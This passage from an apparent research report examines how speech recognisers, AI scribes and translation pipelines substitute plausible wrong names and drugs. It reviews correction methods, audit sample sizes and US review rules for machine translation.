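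To check the results, research assistants named 1,300 speakers in 62 transcripts. They and Gemini both gave a name for 960 of these speakers. The two names were similar in 702 cases and differed substantially in 258.

| How the two names differed | Speakers | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Completely different names | 125 | 48% |
| The assistant gave only part of the name | 85 | 33% |
| Different spellings | 30 | 12% |
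| Gemini gave only part of the name | 16 | 6% |
| Same surname, different first name | 2 | 1% |

Gemini gave a completely different name for 13% of the 960 speakers, and these cases made up 48% of the mismatches. In 86% of them, the name Gemini gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so it had probably attributed one real speaker's words to another.

The test could not detect names that Whisper had mistranscribed, because the assistants also worked from the transcripts. The 13% therefore mostly measures errors in assigning names to speakers, and the assistants may have made some of those errors.

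Martin and Venugopal conclude that few invented names reached their later analysis, which matched speakers to voter records. They base this on the 128 speakers for whom only Gemini gave a name. They say in the main text that under 2% of these names matched a voter, but in the appendix they report 22 matches among the 92 names with more than one word, or 24%. The lower figure may be a share of all 1,300 speakers, since 22 out of 1,300 is 1.7%.

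Neither figure covers the 125 completely different names. Most of those probably belonged to real speakers, so they could easily match voter records. Such errors may do little harm in a study of who attends meetings, because swapping two residents' names leaves the list of participants unchanged. In minutes, the same error would attribute one resident's views to another.

Matching names to an outside list can also introduce errors. To allow for misspellings, the program accepted surnames that sounded alike, and if it found nothing better, it could match a speaker on surname alone. If a transcript had "O'Leary" for "Oyelaran" and the city had one registered voter called O'Leary, the program could give the speaker that voter's age and party. The program was also less likely to match names of African origin, which made up 6.2% of unmatched names and 3.7% of matched ones. Recognition errors and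 differences in voter registration could both have contributed to that gap.

### Wrong drugs in medical notes

AI scribes record a medical consultation, transcribe it and summarise it in a note. Drug names are product names, so a scribe that writes the wrong drug name in an otherwise normal sentence makes a fluent entity substitution.

Entity substitution seems to have happened often in a test by the Canadian province of Ontario. Before approving AI scribes for doctors to buy, officials sent vendors two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to review the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that notes from 12 of the 20 approved systems contained a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.

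The 60% figure is a share of systems, not of drug names. If the two recordings had mentioned five drugs in total and each of the 12 systems had got one wrong, the error rate per drug would have been 12%. Some of the 12 may also have made other mistakes, since the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, describes the category more broadly as incorrect medical information that included misidentified drugs. The institute notes in its summary that the results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

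The vendors could also have made their systems look better than they were by processing a recording several times and submitting the best result, because they produced the notes on their own premises with nobody watching. They did sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a system could win approval with no points for accuracy.

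According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on their own consultations over two months and rated 356 of them. They found invented information in 11.5% of the rated notes. Another 9.3% contained real information from the conversation that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. One of these notes listed an anxiety medication that the patient's spouse was taking.

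The study did not count wrong names separately, though some of its examples are similar errors. One note recorded an ovarian adenoma instead of a different type of ovarian tumour. Another reported the results of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, as those of an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Both wrong terms are plausible, and a reader who had not been at the appointment would have little reason to question them. The doctors who rated the notes had been at the appointments and usually rated them within hours, but they worked from memory and may also have missed errors.

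Doctors report far fewer errors when nobody asks them to assess particular notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers optional comments that doctors at another Californian hospital system submitted through their scribe's app. Doctors left written comments on only 467 of 50,123 consultations. The comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151.

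After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers had 390 left, equivalent to 0.8% of consultations. At Davis, where doctors filled in a form for each note they assessed, 32% of notes had at least one problem. This fortyfold gap is a strong reason not to treat the number of complaints as an error rate. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct a note without telling anyone. However, the gap doesn't measure how many errors went unreported, because the two hospitals used different forms and possibly different scribes.

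The comments give some idea of the kinds of error doctors notice. Of the 390, 18.5% concerned medication and 9.5% confusion over who had said something or who was present. The medication group combines misspelt drug names with wrong doses and instructions, so it is not a count of wrong drugs.

In England, patients have found errors that their doctors missed. One AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a misheard name becoming a different, plausible one.

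The warning behind that report came from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, whose *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) drew on a poll and 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. One patient spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary because they were also a healthcare professional. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

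Fortune (2025) examined an AI-written NHS record that falsely stated that the patient had type 2 diabetes and attributed a document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". Anyone could see that the hospital was suspicious, but only someone who knew the patient's history could tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Police reports and social work

In a memo obtained by GeekWire, prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an "otherwise excellent report", written by police with the help of AI, that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They warned that a reviewing officer could easily miss such an error. The published passage does not show whether the name was a substitution, an invention or a real name from the recording put in the wrong place.

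Tools of this kind can make the cause of an error impossible to establish later. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, one such tool, Axon's Draft One, drafts a report from body-camera audio for an officer to edit. The finished report does not show which words came from the software and which from the officer, so EFF argues that the evidence of how well the tool works is mostly anecdotal. The software also does not track its error rate or the number of errors officers correct, according to the King County memo quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*.

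Research on transcription tools in British social work has the same gap. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. Their views of the tools' accuracy varied widely, but interviews can't establish how often the tools got a name wrong.

### What incident reports leave out

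Incident reports describe failures but not how often the system worked correctly. The news reports about NHK do not give the number of place names in its subtitles, so the share that were wrong could be tiny or large. NHK's search through earlier subtitles is more informative than the original discovery, because NHK found errors that had gone out without anyone stopping the service. But the search covered only a few days and a name that staff already knew to look for.

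Easily noticed errors are also overrepresented in reports. Suppose a system produces 1,000 garbled names and 1,000 fluent but wrong ones. If people notice 80% of the garbled names and 5% of the fluent ones, and report a tenth of those, they will report 80 garbled names and 5 fluent ones. Fluent errors would then be half of the errors but only about 6% of the reports. These percentages are invented, but any large difference in how easily people notice the two types will make the less noticeable type look rarer than it is.

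The people who discovered the errors usually knew something that an ordinary reader would not. Siddaramaiah knew he was alive, and the construction worker knew what he had written. Someone reading a summary of a meeting they did not attend has no such knowledge to check it against.

Even when someone notices an error, the organisation may not connect it with AI. An expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* warns that many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety incident to a particular AI system. A wrong drug in a patient's record could look like a doctor's mistake. To estimate an error rate, an auditor would need to take a random sample of all outputs, including those that drew no complaints, and check the names in them against the recordings.

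Records of AI incidents can also contain fluent errors. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error*, attributes the end of the subtitle service partly to "regulatory intervention". The news reports mention no such intervention and describe the closure as NHK's own decision. In the AI Incident Database's English version of one Japanese news report, the headline places the error in the English subtitles, but the article correctly places it in the Chinese ones.

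## Checks between stages and the oversight of agent pipelines

Most of the people who caught errors in deployed systems already knew the right answer. An organisation that can't count on such readers can repair names before they reach the next stage, or keep enough evidence for someone to check them later. Researchers have tested several repairs, and some of them correct wrong names but also introduce new ones.

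### Correcting a transcript against a list of names

*RECOVER* corrects finished transcripts. It needs several alternative transcripts of the same recording and a list of names that speakers might mention. In the main experiments, Whisper transcribed each recording five times with different amounts of randomness, since a name missing from one transcript might appear in another. The strongest version of the method then took four steps:

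1. A program picked up to 200 names from the list that resembled words in the transcripts.
2. GPT-4o chose the best of the five transcripts and proposed corrections, each of which had to be a name from the list.
3. A program rejected corrections that were spelt too differently from the original words.
4. GPT-4o reviewed the remaining corrections and could ask for one more attempt at a name that the first pass had missed.

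This cut the error rate on words in names by 13% to 49% across five sets of recordings. The study also gives recall $R$, the share of spoken names that the output contains, and precision $P$, the share of names in the output that the speaker really said. Together they give the number of false names for every 100 names spoken:

$$100\,R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right).$$

| Recordings | Errors on name words | Right names per 100 spoken | False names per 100 spoken |
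|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 15.9% → 9.8% | 79.0 → 87.4 | 6.2 → 9.9 |
| Air traffic control | 42.0% → 34.6% | 52.1 → 62.0 | 17.5 → 15.8 |
| Medical speech | 15.6% → 11.9% | 84.0 → 89.1 | 2.2 → 2.6 |
| Common Voice | 17.9% → 9.2% | 70.1 → 84.2 | 1.7 → 7.6 |
| ContextASR-Bench | 3.2% → 2.8% | 96.4 → 96.9 | 3.8 → 4.0 |

On Common Voice, the method restored 14 names in every 100 and added about six false ones. False names became more common in four of the five sets.

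Some of the new false names replaced words that were already wrong. Precision seems to count only names on the list, so a garbled name would not have lowered it. If the corrector changes "cow nose" to "Kansas", the transcript has the same number of wrong names as before, but a reader is less likely to notice the error. The published figures don't separate these cases from those in which the corrector replaced a correct word.

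The spelling rule in step 3 can also allow a wrong name or block the right one. It divides the number of single-letter edits by the length of the longer word, subtracts the result from 1, and requires a score of at least about 0.5. Changing "Kaunas" to "Kansas" takes two edits in six letters, which scores 0.67. If a company's list included Kansas but not Kaunas, the rule would allow the model to replace a correct "Kaunas" with "Kansas". Changing "O'Leary" to "Oyelaran" takes five edits in eight letters and scores only 0.375, so the rule would block the correct repair. The model could still get the name right if one of the other transcripts contained "Oyelaran".

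According to *RECOVER*, an incomplete list is safe because a missing name means a missed correction, not a new error. The Kansas example shows how a missing name could also lead to a new error. In tests on the earnings calls with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the method cut name errors by 28% with the full list and by 8% with a quarter of it. Adding 769 names that nobody had mentioned lowered the gain to 26%. No version of the list made the overall error rate on names worse than leaving the transcript alone, but that rate would not show new errors if the method corrected more than it created.

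The list accounted for most of the improvement. Methods that asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the transcript without a list cut name errors by only 11–13%. When the model had the list and could change anything, it cut them by 33%, slightly more than *RECOVER* did with the same model. But it changed 5.9% of all the words, compared with 0.2% for *RECOVER*, although names made up less than 2% of them. It also left out about 1,100 more words than *RECOVER*. A corrector that drops words freely could fix "Kansas" in one document but delete the van from Vilnius in another.

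### Giving the translator several transcripts

Min and colleagues let the translation system choose between transcripts. They lined up the words shared by the recogniser's five best transcripts of each English sentence. The translation system processed all five and averaged its internal results before choosing each Chinese word. A fuller version also received an encoded form of the audio.

The top-ranked transcript led to the best of the five translations only 45% of the time, which was a good reason to try this. With the top transcript alone, the translations scored 36.8 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, compared with 40.2 with correct transcripts. After one round of training, the new system scored 37.3, recovering about a seventh of that gap. Without the step that lines up the words, the score was only 36.9.

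In one example, the recogniser's first choice misspelt the Golgi apparatus, a part of a cell, as "golgy" and "golji". The fifth transcript had the right spelling, which the translation system could recognise and use because it was the familiar one. With "Kansas" and "Kaunas", the wrong name is more familiar, so the same method could choose "Kansas" even when the recogniser had ranked "Kaunas" first. Min's team did not score names separately, so their results don't show how often this happens.

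### Adding a name list after translation

A list of names can also help at a later stage, though the evidence is limited. In *Charles Locock, Lowcock or Lockhart*, Awiszus, Niehues and colleagues (2024) gave lists of names to teams competing to translate 27 English TED talks into German. The lists included some names from other talks as distractors. Only the team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used the lists. Its language model first corrected the transcript, then revised the whole German translation with the list in its instructions.

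The list raised the share of names translated correctly from 85.8% to 87.7%, and the system copied none of the distractors. These percentages fit a total of 106 names, so the system got two more names right with the list, one person and one organisation. The organisation was WARIF, a women's foundation that the system had called "WRIF" without the list. Several competitors did better without a list, and the best reached 91.5%.

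In the same talks, one system made a fluent entity substitution, translating the name of the doctor Sir Charles Locock as "Sir Charles Lockhart". Two others wrote "Lowcock". Karlsruhe's system got the name right even without the list, so this example isn't evidence that lists prevent such errors.

Giving the list to the recogniser looks more promising. Alibaba's large improvement on listed person names, described earlier, came from using the list while the system still had the audio. A language model revising a translation has no audio to match the listed names against.

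### Correction from the recogniser's internal state

*Listen to the Latents* needs no list. It uses a recogniser that Microsoft built from a text-only language model and compares the internal activity of the two as they process the same words. Where the comparison resembles the pattern typical of names, the method explores up to five possible continuations and ranks them with the help of the text-only model. Elsewhere, it leaves the recogniser's choice alone. The score for each candidate is

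$$0.8\log p_{\text{speech}}+0.2\log p_{\text{text}},$$

where $p_{\text{speech}}$ is the recogniser's probability and $p_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's.

The method reduced the error rate on names from 18.3% to 17.7% without making the rest of the transcript worse. Choosing where to intervene was essential, because mixing in the text-only model at every word raised the overall word error rate from 6.4% to 9.1%.

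In a list of comedians, the recogniser had written "Alistair McGregor", a fluent substitution that the method corrected to "Alistair McGowan". But the method also changed two correct transcriptions, "Bob Caylor" to "Bob Keller" and "Loco" to "Locarno". The paper lists the first few good and bad edits from each set of recordings, so these examples don't show how common either kind is.

Under this formula, a correct name can lose. Suppose the correct name is "Caylor". The recogniser assigns it twice the probability of "Keller", but the text-only model assigns "Keller" 100 times the probability of "Caylor". After weighting, the recogniser favours "Caylor" by a factor of $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$ and the text-only model favours "Keller" by a factor of $100^{0.2}\approx2.51$, so "Keller" wins. Any correction that relies on what is common in text carries this risk, which is greatest for rare names.

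### Why reading the final report is a weak check

Someone who oversees a pipeline usually sees its final output, where fluent errors are hardest to notice. Summarizing may have removed the clues that cast doubt on a name, and later agents may have drawn conclusions from that name. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that the name is correct if they all worked from the same transcript.

*RECOVER* gives some experimental support for checking the audio separately. It also tested replacing the five Whisper transcripts with one from each of five different recognisers. The best version with different recognisers had an error rate of 7.4% on names in the earnings calls, compared with 9.8% for the best version using Whisper alone.

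Different recognisers also supplied more of the missing names than repeated runs of Whisper did. For 16.9% of the name words, Whisper's first transcript did not have the right word but four other recognisers supplied it. Four more Whisper transcripts did so for 4.9%. The first figure is slightly higher than the share of name words that Whisper got wrong on the study's main measure, so the two measures must count matches differently. The gap between 16.9% and 4.9% still suggests that a second system is a better check than running the first one again.

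An organisation choosing a second system should test it on names. Amazon's AWS Transcribe had the lowest word error rate of the five recognisers, at 9.1%, but the highest error rate on name words, at 23.0%.

### What to keep at each handoff

A reviewer can go back to the source only if the pipeline has kept a link to it. The table shows a possible record for "Kansas" in the running example, using the invented probabilities from earlier.

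| What to keep | Example | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the recording | 14 min 32 s | Lets a reviewer play the name at once | Inferred |
| Alternative readings | "Kaunas" | Shows which other names the recogniser considered | *RECOVER* and Min's team tested alternatives as an aid to correction |
| Confidence | 48%, against 41% for "Kaunas" | Helps choose which names to check first | Tested on words in general, not separately on names |
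| History of changes | Written by the recogniser, unchanged since | Shows which stage introduced an error | Inferred |

The record has to stay attached to the name through translation and summary, which is harder than creating the record. A translation usually keeps the order of the sentences, so a program can often match each name to its original. A summariser combines sentences from different parts of a meeting, so a link from "O'Leary" in the summary could lead to the wrong moment in the recording. None of the repair studies tested how reliably a pipeline can preserve such links.

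Passing the record to the next model may not be enough either. Gong and colleagues found that labelling a message as unverified did not stop models from adopting its mistakes. A model that reads "Kansas (48%)" might drop the percentage and write "Kansas". It would be safer for a program to act on the record, for example by holding back a low-confidence name until someone has checked it. This is an inference from their results; they did not test it.

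Alternative readings have a similar limitation. If all five transcripts contain "O'Leary", the record shows no disagreement, and the name looks more certain than it is. A reviewer can still use the position in the recording to listen to what the speaker said.

### Where a small checking budget does most good

Singh and Pawar advise checking the first handoff before any other, because their checks caught most of the false figures there. They consider a check at the last handoff a poor use of money when resources are limited. Only one of the checks' 266 interventions rejected a correct figure.

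That advice is reasonable for a pipeline in which the first stage makes most of the errors, but the experiment could not show that it holds in general. The researchers planted all the errors at the first stage, so an early check was bound to look useful. They also tested only a line of four agents, and note that branching or circular arrangements may behave differently. A check on names would probably raise more false alarms than a check on figures, because names have more acceptable forms.

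The best place to check names also depends on how many documents are made from the transcript. In the earlier example, a meeting mentions 40 names and the summary keeps five. If the summary is the only product, a reviewer can check its five names against the recording with an eighth of the work of checking all 40 in the transcript. This would also catch names that the translator or the summariser got wrong. Checking five random names in the transcript would take the same amount of work but would probably miss most of the names that readers will see.

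An early check is more useful if other agents use the same transcript to write minutes, assign tasks and send emails. Correcting "O'Leary" at the first handoff then keeps the error out of all that work. It also prevents an agent from acting on the name before anyone reads the summary. If the check comes later, the company might already have sent its equipment to Kansas.

A sensible compromise is to check a few important names early, such as people assigned a task, places receiving goods, and drugs a patient will take. A reviewer can then check the names that remain in the final report. This plan follows from the evidence on how errors spread, but none of these studies compared it with checking names at random.

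Disagreement between two recognisers can help to choose which names to review, though both may make the same errors. Reviewers should also, if they can, write down what they hear before they see the machine's version, because seeing it first can prime them, as described earlier.

### How many names an audit needs

Targeted checks catch errors but do not measure how often the system makes them, because the reviewer has deliberately chosen doubtful names. Measuring the error rate requires a random sample. If a share $p$ of the names is wrong, a random sample of $n$ names contains at least one error with probability

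$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of names, $n$ has to be at least

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1,$$

which means checking 299 names. On average, such a sample would contain three errors.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share $s$ of them, $ps$ replaces $p$ in the formula. Fewer than half of the reviewers in Harrington's pilot study corrected wrong place names even when they had the recording, so setting $s$ to 50% is not especially pessimistic.

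| Share of names that are wrong | Sample if the reviewer recognises every error | Sample if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the reviewer has only the transcript, $s$ is zero for errors that the recogniser introduced, so no sample is large enough to reveal them. Auditing against the recording is better, even if it means checking fewer names.

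An organisation could estimate $s$ by planting plausible wrong names in some of the documents and counting how many the reviewer finds. The planted names have to be as convincing as real errors, since a reviewer who finds every obvious error, such as "cow nose", may still miss a plausible one, such as "Kansas". The organisation would also need to remove the planted names before anyone used the documents.

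The formula also treats each name as a separate chance of finding an error. If a system always writes the same wrong name for the same person, checking 299 mentions of 30 people is closer to making 30 checks than 299. A better sample would take one or two names from each of many recordings, with varied speakers and sound quality. A small archive needs a somewhat smaller sample. If ten of its 1,000 names are wrong, about 260 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

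An audit can find no errors even when the system makes some. If the reviewer would have recognised any error, finding none in a sample of 299 names is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a system that writes 100,000 names a year would still get almost 1,000 of them wrong.

Checking names against the recording is modest work if the pipeline has kept timestamps. At half a minute per name, a reviewer can check 299 names in two and a half hours. Without timestamps, the reviewer might have to listen to several minutes of a meeting to find each one.

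### What rules require

In the United States, healthcare providers that receive federal funding have to arrange human review of some machine translations. The requirement comes from a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare. As eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* sets out, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

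- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source material contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The requirement was still in force in July 2026, although a court had struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025. The court's order, which Federal Register (2026) summarises, covers provisions that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity and does not affect the section on translation. The US health department, HHS, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the remaining protections, including those against discrimination based on national origin.

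This rule could catch many translation errors and still miss a misheard name. Suppose an AI scribe writes the wrong drug in an English note and another system translates the note into Spanish. A translator who compares the two texts will find the same drug in both and can approve the translation. The regulation also requires language assistance to be accurate, which arguably covers the mistake, but the required review does not include comparing the note with the recording. An English summary of an English consultation falls outside the translation requirement.

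A separate provision covers live speech and requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the review requirement covers machine interpreting as well as written translation. But the regulation's sentence on machine translation mentions only translation, so a provider could reasonably want legal advice before relying on either reading.

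Other federal policy encourages wider use of machine translation. In July 2025, the Justice Department advised agencies to cut non-essential multilingual services and use AI for the translations they still needed, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists saving money among the reasons. The guidance is for federal agencies and did not remove the review requirement for healthcare providers, but agencies that follow it may produce more machine translations with fewer people to check them.

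The health regulation covers a single stage, so it offers little help with errors that pass between AI systems. Singh and Pawar's advice addresses that problem directly, but it is a researchers' recommendation with no legal force.

### The case against heavy checking

Checking every name can cost more than the errors do. Suppose 5% of names are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each check costs 50 cents. Catching one error then takes 40 checks on average and costs \$20. That is worth it for a drug name in a patient's record, but not for most names in the notes of a weekly catch-up, where a colleague can correct the mistake in seconds.

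Automatic correction is much cheaper. *RECOVER* cost \$13.57 per 1,000 segments with GPT-4o and 84 cents with GPT-4o-mini, at the prices in the paper. The earnings calls were split into segments of about a minute, so correcting an hour of speech cost roughly 73 cents with GPT-4o and 5 cents with GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, cost less than GPT-4o-mini and corrected slightly more name errors. All three models are now old, and newer ones may make better corrections for the same price.

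Delay is a bigger obstacle for live services. *RECOVER* typically took about six seconds per segment with GPT-4o and eleven with Llama. That delay doesn't matter for meeting minutes sent out the next morning, but subtitles six seconds behind a speaker are hard to follow. A live service can give the recogniser or translator an approved list of its most sensitive names in advance, and correct the recording afterwards.

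Correction also helps less when the transcript is already good. On ContextASR-Bench, where Whisper got 96% of names right, *RECOVER* restored 0.5 names per 100 and added about 0.25 false ones. If a false name does more harm than a missing or garbled one, the transcript may have been better uncorrected. The method was much more useful on air traffic control recordings, where it restored 10 names per 100 and reduced the number of false ones.

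These costs are a reason to check selectively, as the health regulation does by limiting human review to important or difficult texts. But it may not be clear at the time how important a name will become. A name in the notes of a routine meeting can turn up a year later in a dispute over who approved a payment. Keeping the recording and its timestamps would let an organisation check the name then, rather than check every name in advance. However, recordings take up space and can contain private information, so some organisations will have good reasons to delete them, even though nobody can then check the names against the speech.
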